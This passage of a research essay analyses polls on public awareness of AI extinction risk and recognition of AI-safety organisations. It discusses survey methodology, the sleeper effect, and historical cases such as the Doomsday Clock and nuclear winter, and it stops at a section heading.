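In a sample of 300, August's 34 per cent is 102 people and December's 24 per cent is 72, so the latest rise amounts to 30 respondents. The standard error measures how much a result like this would vary by chance. For August it is √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300), or about 2.7 percentage points, where 0.34 is the share who named AI, 0.66 is the share who didn't and 300 is the number of respondents. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, which gives about 29 to 39 per cent for August and about 19 to 29 per cent for December.

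Awareness probably rose between December and August, even though the two ranges touch at 29. If nothing had changed, the December sample would have to be unluckily low and the August sample unluckily high, and both are unlikely to happen at once. The right calculation uses the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 3.7 points. This gives the 10-point rise an interval of about 3 to 17 points, so the survey is too small to show whether the rise was small or large.

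If the earlier surveys were the same size, the increase from 12 to 15 per cent in the year to April 2024 could easily be chance, but the increase from 7 to 34 per cent over the whole series is too large to be explained that way.

The Observatory's title also claims that "the curve is steepening", which is harder to establish. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is 0.8 points a month, give or take about 1.1, so the pace may not have changed. The Observatory describes the steepening as more speculative than the rise itself.

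These calculations also assume random samples, which Prolific does not provide. Its members have chosen to do paid tasks online, and they probably hear more about AI than people who seldom use the internet. If so, every figure in the series is too high for the country as a whole. The rise is more reliable than the individual figures because the same bias affects each survey, unless Prolific's membership changed or the summer's news reached heavy internet users first.

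### Agreeing when the question mentions AI

Prompted agreement is about twice as high. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A Common Dreams headline reported the result as 63 per cent of Americans fearing AI could end humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the figure more exactly, as the share who see at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Without the last group, the figure is 37 per cent.

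Voters on the left and right gave similar answers. On each side, 17 per cent thought destruction almost certain, though 26 per cent of those on the left called the risk significant, compared with 17 per cent on the right.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gives a higher figure. In its poll, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The sample was 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Politico's respondents judged how big the risk was, while Quinnipiac's said how they felt about the possibility, so the ten-point difference between the polls doesn't show that concern rose in a fortnight. A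 person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could reasonably call that a low risk and still be very concerned about it.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. So the 73 per cent includes many people whose main fear is misuse, although most specialists who warn of extinction have been worried about AI takeover.

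The answers a survey offers can also push a figure up. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 85 per cent of 1,690 US adults were concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, but the only choices were "very concerned", "somewhat concerned" and "not at all concerned". Quinnipiac also offered "not so concerned", which 14 per cent chose. Without that option, some of Verasight's respondents who were only slightly worried probably chose "somewhat concerned".

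Verasight's survey gives little reason to think that loss of control stands out from the other dangers in people's minds. Respondents were about as worried by most of the others on the list. 87 per cent had some concern about AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, 87 per cent about job losses and 90 per cent about cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. They were not simply agreeing with whatever they read, since only 65 per cent were concerned that the United States would fall behind China.

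CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another autumn poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People could think this because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills, so the figure shouldn't be counted as evidence of concern about extinction.

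#### Why the two kinds of figure differ

The gap was even wider in April 2023. That month, 12 per cent of the Observatory's respondents named AI, while YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned (19 and 27 per cent respectively).

YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. Someone who shared that ranking would fill the Observatory's three places before reaching AI, even if they sincerely worried about it. People also have to think of AI themselves to answer an open question, whereas with a closed question they only have to react to it. Saying "somewhat concerned" is easy, and being asked by a pollster suggests that sensible people take the idea seriously.

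Unprompted awareness leaves out people who would worry if reminded of the risk, and prompted agreement includes people who had never thought about it. Communicators need both measures. If agreement is high and awareness is low, people will accept the claim when they hear it but won't bring it up themselves.

In 2023, the share of people who expressed concern about extinction from AI when prompted was nearly four times the share who thought of it unprompted. By the late summer of 2026, it was about twice. These ratios are crude because the pollsters and their questions differed, but many people who would once only have agreed that AI might cause extinction now seem to think of it unprompted.

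#### What people mean when they agree

The best evidence on this comes from a poll of 2,407 US adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, taken in the week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. But 68 per cent worried only a little, or not at all, about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

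The same people also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 per cent. The mean was 26 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. An estimated 13 per cent of the public thought there was no chance. Members of the public, like the experts who signed the statement, therefore seem to have agreed with it while holding very different estimates of the risk from one another.

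People's estimates depended heavily on how they were asked to express them. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) had asked 2,444 adults in a similar poll about extinction within 10 and 50 years. Respondents chose from a scale of words instead of giving numbers, and an estimated 66 per cent of the public thought extinction "not at all likely". Few people can have changed their minds by June, though the longer period in the June poll may account for some of the difference. The answer format may also matter, since somebody who thinks the chance is 1 per cent may well choose "not at all likely" from a list of phrases, and people with no firm view may write a middling number when given a blank space for a percentage.

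Questions about policy have the same weakness. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. PauseAI and an opponent could therefore each honestly cite a poll of Americans that supports their position.

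Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may not vote on the issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

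Voters who didn't choose AI may still care about it, since it could be third on their list. People also tend to choose issues that politicians are already fighting over. The poll came before the July break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so it cannot show whether those events made AI a higher priority. But it does show that far more people can believe in the risk than treat it as a priority. BlueDot Impact had described the same pattern in Britain.

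| When | What people were asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | To list three possible causes of extinction | 12% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46% very or somewhat | YouGov |
| June 2023 | Whether extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% agreed | Jamie E and Moss |
| May–June 2026 | Whether AI was likely to cause extinction | 27% said likely | Jain |
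| August 2026 | To list three possible causes of extinction | 34% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| September 2026 | How great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% significant or almost certain | The Blaze |
| September 2026 | How concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat | Quinnipiac University |

### How many people claim to know a name they have never heard

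Pollsters usually measure name recognition by showing people a list and asking which names they have heard of. But people sometimes claim to recognise things that do not exist. A lure item, which is an invented name hidden in the list, shows how often they do this.

Rethink Priorities uses lures, or made-up terms, in Pulse, its regular survey of what Americans know and think about charities and causes. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports answers from about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, weighted to match the adult population. Its list of terms included the real term "effective altruism" and the lure "Globally Neutral Advocacy".

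Of every 100 American adults in this survey, twelve say they have heard of effective altruism, and eight say they have heard of Globally Neutral Advocacy, which is an invented term. Subtracting the eight from the twelve leaves four who may really know effective altruism, if people are equally likely to falsely claim they know either term. They may not be, because "altruism" may be a more familiar word than any in the invented term.

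Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who said they had at least a basic understanding of effective altruism to explain it in their own words. To meet the stricter of two standards, an answer had to refer clearly to one of its main ideas, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with it. Vaguer answers along the right lines met only the looser standard, and definitions copied from the internet met neither. Of the original 100 people, twelve had claimed to know the term, but only one or two met even the looser standard and about one met the stricter.

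The harder test is probably a little too strict. A communications officer might still want to count someone who has seen "effective altruism" in a newspaper but can't say what it is. The share who have come across the name could be closer to the 4 per cent left by subtraction than to the 1 or 2 per cent who could explain it, but either figure is far below 12 per cent.

People falsely claim to know some invented names more often than others. *Pulse 2024*, the write-up of the survey's first wave, reports that only about 2 per cent of people claimed to know an invented person called Jim Spacer. People have nothing to recognise in a made-up personal name, but a made-up phrase can contain words they know. Fewer people claimed to know "longtermism", the view that protecting the long-term future should be a moral priority, than a meaningless phrase; the figure for longtermism was 5 per cent. For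 "effective giving" it was 21 per cent, but the researchers suspect that most of these people simply understood the two words.

Real organisations can benefit from the same mistake. The Humane League, an animal-welfare charity, did surprisingly well in the first wave. Readers of the results suggested people had confused it with the much better-known Humane Society, or possibly with the pop group the Human League.

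### Which names people recognise

Pulse shows that far more people knew of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, than of the organisations around existential risk. OpenAI was familiar to 62 per cent of people, about the same as Doctors Without Borders at 63 per cent. Only 4 per cent knew of Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of research on AI risk, and about 1 per cent knew of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and encourages them to work on the problem. The figure for 80,000 Hours fell further when people who claimed to know it had to pick out what it did from several options.

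Individual researchers were no better known. Nick Bostrom was no more familiar than a lure item such as Jim Spacer, at 1 to 2 per cent, more than ten years after *Superintelligence* made him the field's best-known author. Some respondents may have heard of him, but the survey cannot distinguish so few people from those who falsely recognise a name. Sam Altman was familiar to only 18 per cent, although he ran a company that most Americans had heard of. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed and who had publicly promoted effective altruism, was slightly better known, at 20 per cent.

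Recognition of the AI companies has probably grown since then. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) used a YouGov panel to ask 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which firms they had heard of. 74 per cent said they had heard of OpenAI and 47 per cent said the same of Anthropic. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so over-claiming can account for very little of these figures. Over-claiming would matter much more for an organisation that only 1 or 2 per cent of people had actually heard of.

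Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who had not studied beyond high school. The researchers did not ask how people had come across each company. Anthropic was in the news at the time for a dispute with the US Department of Defense, so some people may have heard of it without hearing its warnings about AI.

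People seem to know products better than the companies that make them. In Verasight's June survey, 90 per cent had heard of "ChatGPT (OpenAI)" and 51 per cent of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". In a separate survey in March, 74 per cent had heard of OpenAI and 15 per cent of xAI. The surveys covered different groups, which could account for some of the gap. But DeepSeek, which both surveys listed under the same name, was less well known in Verasight's, at 31 per cent compared with 42, so the difference between the surveys probably doesn't explain why the product names did better. If millions of people can use ChatGPT without learning who makes it, few are likely to remember an institute mentioned once, late in a news story.

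| Name | Share who claimed to have heard of it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 90% | Verasight, June 2026 |
| OpenAI | 74% | Alvarez and colleagues, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | 62% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |
| Gates Foundation | 59% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 51% | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 47% | Alvarez and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Sam Altman | 18% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |
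| Globally Neutral Advocacy (invented) | 8% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |
| Moros (invented) | 1.8% | Alvarez and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Nick Bostrom | 1–2% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | About 1% | Jamie E and Moss, early 2025 |

Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports an April survey that asked 2,000 adults for their opinion of "Dario Amodei (Anthropic)". Fifty per cent said they were not familiar with Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive. Some of the others may not have known who he was either, since 24 per cent were neither favourable nor unfavourable, which is an easy answer for someone who has never heard of him. The remaining 26 per cent expressed an opinion, but some of them may have been judging the company.

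The survey also does not show that Amodei had become better known than Altman. Pulse counted people who said they knew Altman, while Verasight counted people who said they did not know Amodei. People who are unsure or not paying attention are in neither group, so the second method makes a person look more famous.

### No figures for the main research and campaign groups

None of these write-ups reports how many people have heard of MIRI, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, whom people associate with the risk, or where they first heard of it. The claim that the concern is better known than the organisations behind it is therefore inferred from how many people have heard of proxies for those organisations: a large funder, a careers charity, a famous author and the movement that many of the field's staff came from.

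The evidence still strongly suggests that research groups are less well known than the risk. About a third of the Observatory's respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction, while recognition of the proxies was 4 per cent or less once the explanation test had removed false claims of having heard of effective altruism. To be as well known as the risk, a research group would have to be several times as familiar as Open Philanthropy, and more familiar than Altman was in early 2025.

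The proxies could still be misleading for two reasons. Pulse's second wave ended in April 2025, before the book by MIRI's leaders, the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence and the events of 2026, so some of these groups may have become better known since. Open Philanthropy may also be a poor guide to how well known the Future of Life Institute is, because funders and careers advisers have less reason to seek publicity than a group that publishes open letters.

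A direct survey would not be hard to run, but it would need to include an invented organisation with a name as plausible as "Center for AI Safety", such as "National Institute for Responsible AI". The real name is made entirely of familiar words, so many people would probably claim to know it, just as people claimed to know Globally Neutral Advocacy. Researchers would also have to ask people who claimed to know either organisation what it does. To measure source attribution directly, they could follow the Observatory's open question by asking those who name AI where they got the idea.

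It is also unclear what level of recognition these groups should expect. Ben West, a reader of the 2025 Pulse results, collected past figures for other movements and thought effective altruism compared rather well, though he described this as a quick project. Awareness can also be much higher among the people an organisation most wants to reach than in the country as a whole. In 2024 Rethink Priorities said its work at elite American universities suggested that average awareness of effective altruism there could be above 10 per cent, several times the national figure. That might satisfy an institute looking for researchers, but one that hopes to influence voters needs to be known more widely.

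## Why can a concern become known while the groups behind it stay unknown?

At least six things could explain why more people know of the danger from AI than know of the groups that first studied it. People may forget who made a claim sooner than they forget the claim. Famous people who repeat the claim may get the credit. Organisers of joint statements may stay in the background so that rivals will sign. Groups may close, change their names or have names that sound alike. Some may never have tried to reach the public. And people may learn company names by using products, which research groups don't offer.

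Several of these explanations could be true at once. No published study appears to have tested any of them on AI risk, so the evidence comes from laboratory psychology experiments, research on online news and two older efforts to warn the public about nuclear war.

### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film seemed to influence them more after nine weeks than after five days, although persuasion usually fades. The researchers called this delayed rise the sleeper effect. They suggested that the soldiers resisted the message at first because they distrusted its source, but later forgot the source and still remembered the message.

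The effect depends on a discounting cue, psychologists' term for a reason to doubt a message. Suppose an AI company warns that AI could end humanity, and a reader takes this for a sales pitch. At first, the suspicion keeps the argument from persuading the reader. If the reader later stops connecting the argument with the company, they may believe it more after a month than on the first day.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether the effect is real. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". They found it mostly when people read the message before learning of the reason to doubt it. In their view, the message and the reason for doubt act like two opposing messages, and the second fades faster.

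*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on people who had received a message along with a reason to doubt it. It measured changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, to compare studies that used different scales. Agreement with the message rose by an average of 0.08 between the first test and the follow-up. But it rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so the message probably did not cause the rise. Among people who had a reason to trust the message, such as a credible source, agreement fell by about 0.2.

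Agreement clearly rose later, by about 0.25, only when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message, for instance because they had read it more than once or it affected them personally. The kind of doubt also seemed to matter. Agreement later rose by 0.22 when researchers added a note saying that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when they attributed the message to a source that people distrusted.

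Most news about AI does not meet these conditions. Headlines often name the speaker before giving the argument, and a distrusted source produced no delayed rise when it was named first. The conditions are more closely met when someone reads a warning signed by AI companies and then a critic's comment that it is marketing. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the similar possibility that readers who see a false news story again without its warning label will go back to believing it.

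#### Do people really forget the source first?

In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive as distrust of its source wears off, but the obscurity of research groups is mainly a matter of memory. The effect wouldn't apply to a group that nobody distrusts, though people could still forget the group's name.

The experiments contain little evidence on this. Only 11 of the 72 data sets included the share of people who could later recall the reason for doubt. That share was below 10 per cent in ten of them and 36 per cent in the other. But in nine of the 11, people were trying to recall a disclaimer or similar remark, not a source. They also forgot much of the message itself. Kumkale and Albarracín found only two experiments that measured memory for both the source and the arguments at the follow-up, and in both, people remembered more of the arguments.

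Hovland had already doubted that people simply forget the source of a claim. In experiments he published with Walter Weiss in 1951, people could still remember the distrusted sources at the follow-up. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people still remember the source but no longer think of it when they think of the claim.

Most people have probably never taken in the names of those warning about AI, either because they did not come across them or did not notice them. People who had only forgotten who warned them should still recognise the right name on a list, but Open Philanthropy and Nick Bostrom did badly in surveys that used lists. Forgetting can explain why people know the concern but not the groups behind it only among those who once knew a name.

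### What online readers remember

Newspapers have a similar problem getting their names remembered. In *'I Saw the News on Facebook'*, Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017) tracked which news stories members of a British YouGov panel opened on their computers, with their permission. Between 10 and 48 hours later, they asked the members to pick from a list the website where they had read a particular story. 1,609 adults answered questions about 3,128 visits.

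People who had reached the story from another page on the same website named the outlet correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who had come from social media and 37 per cent for those who had come from a search engine. Social media and search visitors remembered the route more often than the outlet, with 67 per cent and 57 per cent respectively able to say how they had found the story. *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, a later analysis of the same kind of data, confirms that the route makes a large difference after allowing for people's backgrounds and media habits.

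American readers did about as well. Pew Research Center questioned more than 2,000 adults twice a day for a week in 2016 for *How Americans Encounter, Recall and Act Upon Digital News*. Those who had followed a link could name the outlet 56 per cent of the time. Fortune (2017) reported that about 10 per cent of people who clicked links named Facebook itself as the source of their news.

In the British study, people remembered stories better than the outlets that published them. When Kalogeropoulos and Newman showed people the headline, 95 per cent said they remembered reading the story. This is the closest evidence from everyday life that people remember a claim but forget its source. However, it overstates how well they remember the claim, because recognising a headline is easy. The researchers also describe no check with invented headlines, which would have shown how many people say they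 remember any plausible headline.

Readers were much better at naming the outlet they used most. They got it right 80 per cent of the time when they came from social media and 72 per cent when they came from search. If familiar names are easier to remember, a little-known institute will tend to stay little known. But guessing could account for some of the difference. Someone who gets most of their news from the *Guardian* and can't remember where they read a story will often be right if they guess the *Guardian*. Readers who didn't name the right outlet usually said they couldn't remember, and the next most common answer was the BBC.

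A research group has a harder time making its name known than any of these outlets, because a newspaper prints its name on every page, while a story may mention an institute only once, well into the text. The subject of the story might help a little, because readers who came from social media named the outlet for 57 per cent of political stories and 31 per cent of stories about celebrities. The study can't distinguish people who forgot the name within two days from people who never noticed it.

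### Famous messengers

Readers already know who Stephen Hawking is but have to learn what the Future of Humanity Institute is. This could explain why the 2014 warnings are easier to remember as Hawking's and Musk's than as the product of a decade's work in Oxford and California.

People don't always forget the source of a claim before the claim itself. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) reports three experiments in which readers saw weak arguments from people they had reason to trust. The arguments put readers off at first, but those who had concentrated on the communicator could become more persuaded over time, because they forgot the poor arguments and kept their good impression of the communicator. Someone who heard Hawking's remark to the BBC might similarly remember that a great physicist was afraid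 of AI, but not why. What people remember seems to depend partly on what they were paying attention to.

People can credit a messenger for a warning only if they know who the messenger is, and many of the people who have warned about AI are not famous. Even Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are unfamiliar to many Americans. Most of the measured rise in unprompted awareness also came after April 2024, about ten years after Hawking's warnings. By then, many people may have been hearing about the danger from "experts" or "the industry" rather than from anyone whose name they would remember.

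It is also unclear whether an institute would have done better without a celebrity, since newspapers might have ignored the story altogether. The explanation that the celebrity takes attention from the institute holds only if readers of the same story without the celebrity would remember the institute better.

### Joint statements

An open letter is most impressive when people who usually disagree sign it. The head of a company is unlikely to sign a letter that seems to belong to a competitor or a campaign group, so the organiser has reason to make its own name less prominent than the signatories' names. Non-profits arranged or supported most of the main statements on AI risk, but reporters mostly wrote about who had signed.

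People can be more likely to believe a campaign's case when somebody else makes it. When scientists presented findings in 1983 on the climatic effects of nuclear war, Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* quoted Randall Kehler of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, who was pleased that nobody could dismiss the study as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists".

The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute published their AI letters on their own websites, where any reader could see who was responsible, so it would be too strong to say they hid. The idea that they kept a low profile to win signatures is an inference from the design of the letters. It also can't explain the whole gap, because very few people had heard of 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy either, and those groups did not depend on open letters to make themselves known.

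### Names that change, vanish or sound alike

In 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that runs courses on technology. The institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly so that people would stop confusing the two. Someone who attended the summit in 2010 could read about MIRI in 2023 without realising that MIRI had run it. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, so its name now appears mostly in accounts of the past. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

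Other names are easy to mix up, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety is called CAIS for short, while CAISI is part of the US government. These names are similar combinations of common words, and a newcomer can't tell from them which group wrote a letter and which one tests AI models. Similar names can inflate a group's recognition in a survey, as probably happened with the Humane League, but they also prevent people from learning which group did what.

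These groups may have lost some recognition by changing their names, but they had little to begin with. 80,000 Hours has had the same unusual name since 2011, and hardly any Americans know it. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute also came too late to explain why the concern is better known than the groups, because the institute was still open in 2023, when the concern reached a mass audience.

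### Groups that were not trying to reach the public

Some groups are obscure because they addressed audiences other than the general public and had little to gain from being widely known. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote mainly for academics. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research results private by default, because it feared that some might help people build dangerous systems.

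When MIRI changed course in 2024, it wrote that many people who knew about the risk "have largely kept silent about it over the years", or had discussed it only with other insiders. It also said it was about to raise funds for the first time in five years. During those years MIRI did not have to keep its name in front of the public, unlike charities such as Doctors Without Borders, which depend on public donations.

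Even MIRI's new strategy put recognition of the institute second. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff. MIRI also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians respond to their constituents. However, it asked supporters to make AI risk a normal subject among friends and family, which they can do without mentioning the institute. MIRI did not plan to make Eliezer Yudkowsky more famous, because demands on his time and energy were already holding the institute back, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

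The same document shows that MIRI cared about its reputation. It planned a new website partly to establish its credibility, and imagined people hearing about the risk on a talk show and then looking MIRI up. MIRI is also only one group. The Future of Life Institute has sought publicity since 2015, so if addressing narrow audiences were the main reason groups stay unknown, it should be much better known than MIRI. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this. Surveys of MIRI's name recognition from before and after 2024 would be especially useful, because they would show whether a group that starts seeking attention gets it.

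### Products and repeated contact

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them learn who makes it. But they could read about AI every day and have no practical reason to learn the name of a research group.

The surveys by Jamie E and Moss are consistent with this. Recognition of OpenAI rose by 7 percentage points between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, which they attribute to the growing popularity of ChatGPT. Over the same period, recognition of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX fell by 3 points as the scandal dropped out of the news. Recognition of the other organisations connected with effective altruism did not change. Recognition of a name therefore seems to depend on whether people keep encountering it, but the surveys did not ask how people had heard of OpenAI, which was also in the news a great deal.

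An organisation can become well known without a product. Doctors Without Borders and the Gates Foundation were about as well known as OpenAI in early 2025, though few Americans have been treated by Doctors Without Borders or received a Gates Foundation grant. Doctors Without Borders has had years of publicity from its appeals and disaster work, and the Gates Foundation from its founder's name. A product is probably one of several ways to expose people to a name repeatedly, and most research groups have had none of them.

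### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* made its concern known through the Doomsday Clock. Scientists in Chicago who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin* in 1945 to warn people about nuclear weapons. For the cover of the June 1947 issue, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight, a time she chose because it looked good on the page. After the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the Clock to three minutes to midnight. From then on, the Clock was a running estimate of how close the world was to catastrophe. The *Bulletin* now also considers climate change and new technologies, including AI. In January 2025 it set the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight.

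The Clock ties the claim that the risk of extinction is growing to the *Bulletin*. Any expert can make that claim, but only the *Bulletin* can move the Clock, so a reporter who covers the change has good reason to name the magazine. The *Bulletin* now makes the announcement every January, which gives people the regular contact that they would otherwise get from a product. The Clock has also outlived its creators without becoming known as Einstein's, even though the magazine's early sponsors included Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, who were both far more famous than the *Bulletin*.

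The case therefore supports the explanations based on stable names and repeated contact, and it suggests that famous supporters need not overshadow an organisation. It doesn't test whether people forget sources faster than claims. The public may also know the Clock much better than the *Bulletin*. Fans of the heavy metal band Iron Maiden, for example, could have picked up the image from its 1984 hit "2 Minutes to Midnight" without hearing of the magazine. If most people who recognise the Clock can't say who sets it, the *Bulletin* has a smaller version of the AI groups' problem.

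### Nuclear winter and Carl Sagan

In the early 1980s the scientists Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan studied how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. They concluded that average temperatures could fall by 15 to 25°C, enough to ruin harvests around the world and possibly to cause human extinction. Their paper listed Turco first and Sagan last.

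The public heard about nuclear winter from Sagan before the journal *Science* published the paper. Sagan described the danger in *Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article for *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than ten million Americans. He had presented the television series *Cosmos* and was probably the best-known scientist in the country. The article appeared on 30 October, just before a two-day conference in Washington on the biological effects of nuclear war. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the conference organisers had hired the public-relations agency Porter & Novelli in April. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine and its article was hostile to the effort, but a critic had little need to invent the hiring of an agency.

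The agency and the magazine article spread the idea quickly, and it became associated with Carl Sagan. Time reported the following week that two groups of scientists had done the work, one of them headed by "Cornell Astronomer and TV Personality Carl Sagan". Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, which relies on the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, a family friend of Sagan's who knew all five authors. Congress invited Sagan to debate nuclear winter in 1984, the Pope later asked him to discuss it, and in 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan's influence to Ronald Reagan.

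This strongly supports the view that famous messengers take the credit, but Sagan's co-authors also had reason to let him take it. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine reports that Pollack asked Sagan for help, and that Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections. Sagan's fame was useful to the scientists because they could not safely campaign under their employer's name. The case therefore also gives some support to the idea that groups stay unknown because they avoid publicity.

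Critics also helped tie the idea to him, because a single celebrity is easier to attack than a calculation by five people. Smithsonian magazine compares this with the treatment of Rachel Carson, whose opponents still write as though she alone ended the careless use of the insecticide DDT, although many scientists had done the research.

The case of nuclear winter suggests that people can remember who raised a concern. They associated it with Carl Sagan for years, though they gave him too much credit for the work. The comparison with research groups is limited, because there was no institute for the public to learn about. The five authors did not all work for the same employer, and their only common name was TTAPS, which scientists made from their initials. The claim that people associated the idea with Sagan alone comes from biographers and journalists, who had no survey to check it against.

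### How a survey experiment could test the explanations

A researcher could test most of the explanations by inventing an AI research institute and varying how people hear about it. Because the institute would be new to everyone, anyone who named it later would have learned the name in the experiment. Each participant would read two short news stories a few days apart, both reporting the institute's warning that AI could cause human extinction. A computer would randomly assign each participant one version of every feature in the table.

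| Feature | First version | Second version | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | An unknown researcher from the institute | A famous scientist speaking for the institute | Famous messengers take the credit |
| Format | The institute's own report | A joint statement that the institute organised | Signatories overshadow the organiser |
| Name | The same name in both stories | A new name in the second story, with a note of the change | Name changes prevent recognition |
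| Contact | Reading only | Reading, and using a free quiz from the institute's website | People learn names through products |

Half the participants would answer questions straight after the second story and the other half four weeks later. No one would be tested twice, because the first test would remind them of the name. The researcher would first ask an open question about who had given the warning, then show a list of institutes that included lures. Participants would also try to pick out the warning from among similar claims they had not read. With lures in both lists, the researcher could fairly compare memory for the source with memory for the claim.

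If people can name the institute right after seeing its warning, but four weeks later can no longer name it and still recognise the warning, they have forgotten the source faster than the claim. If they can't name the institute right after seeing the warning, they never took in the name, and the remedy would be to present it more memorably.

The smaller the difference an experiment is meant to detect, the more people it needs. Suppose 15 per cent of those who read about an unknown researcher could name the institute after four weeks, compared with 10 per cent of those who read about a famous scientist. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the experiment would need 7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05², or about 680 people, for each version. The factor 7.84 comes from the 80 and 5 per cent. Since every participant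 sees one version of each feature, the same 1,360 people could serve for all four comparisons. If a quarter of them failed to return after four weeks, the experiment would need about 1,800 recruits for the later test, plus about 1,360 for the immediate one.

The experiment could not show whether groups are unknown because they avoided attention. To test that, a historian would have to count each group's interviews, press releases and public events year by year, and compare the totals with how often newspapers mentioned the group. The experiment also covered only four weeks, whereas concern about AI spread over two decades, and participants probably read a news story more carefully than they would outside a study.

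## What does an organisation gain or lose when the concern is tied to its name?

The organisations that first studied the danger from AI might not benefit from being better known. Recognition can bring money, applicants and politicians' attention, but it also gives critics an organisation to investigate. Much of the evidence is about political parties, a large funder and the AI companies, which are all better known than a typical research group or have attracted more scrutiny.

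### Money, recruits and invitations

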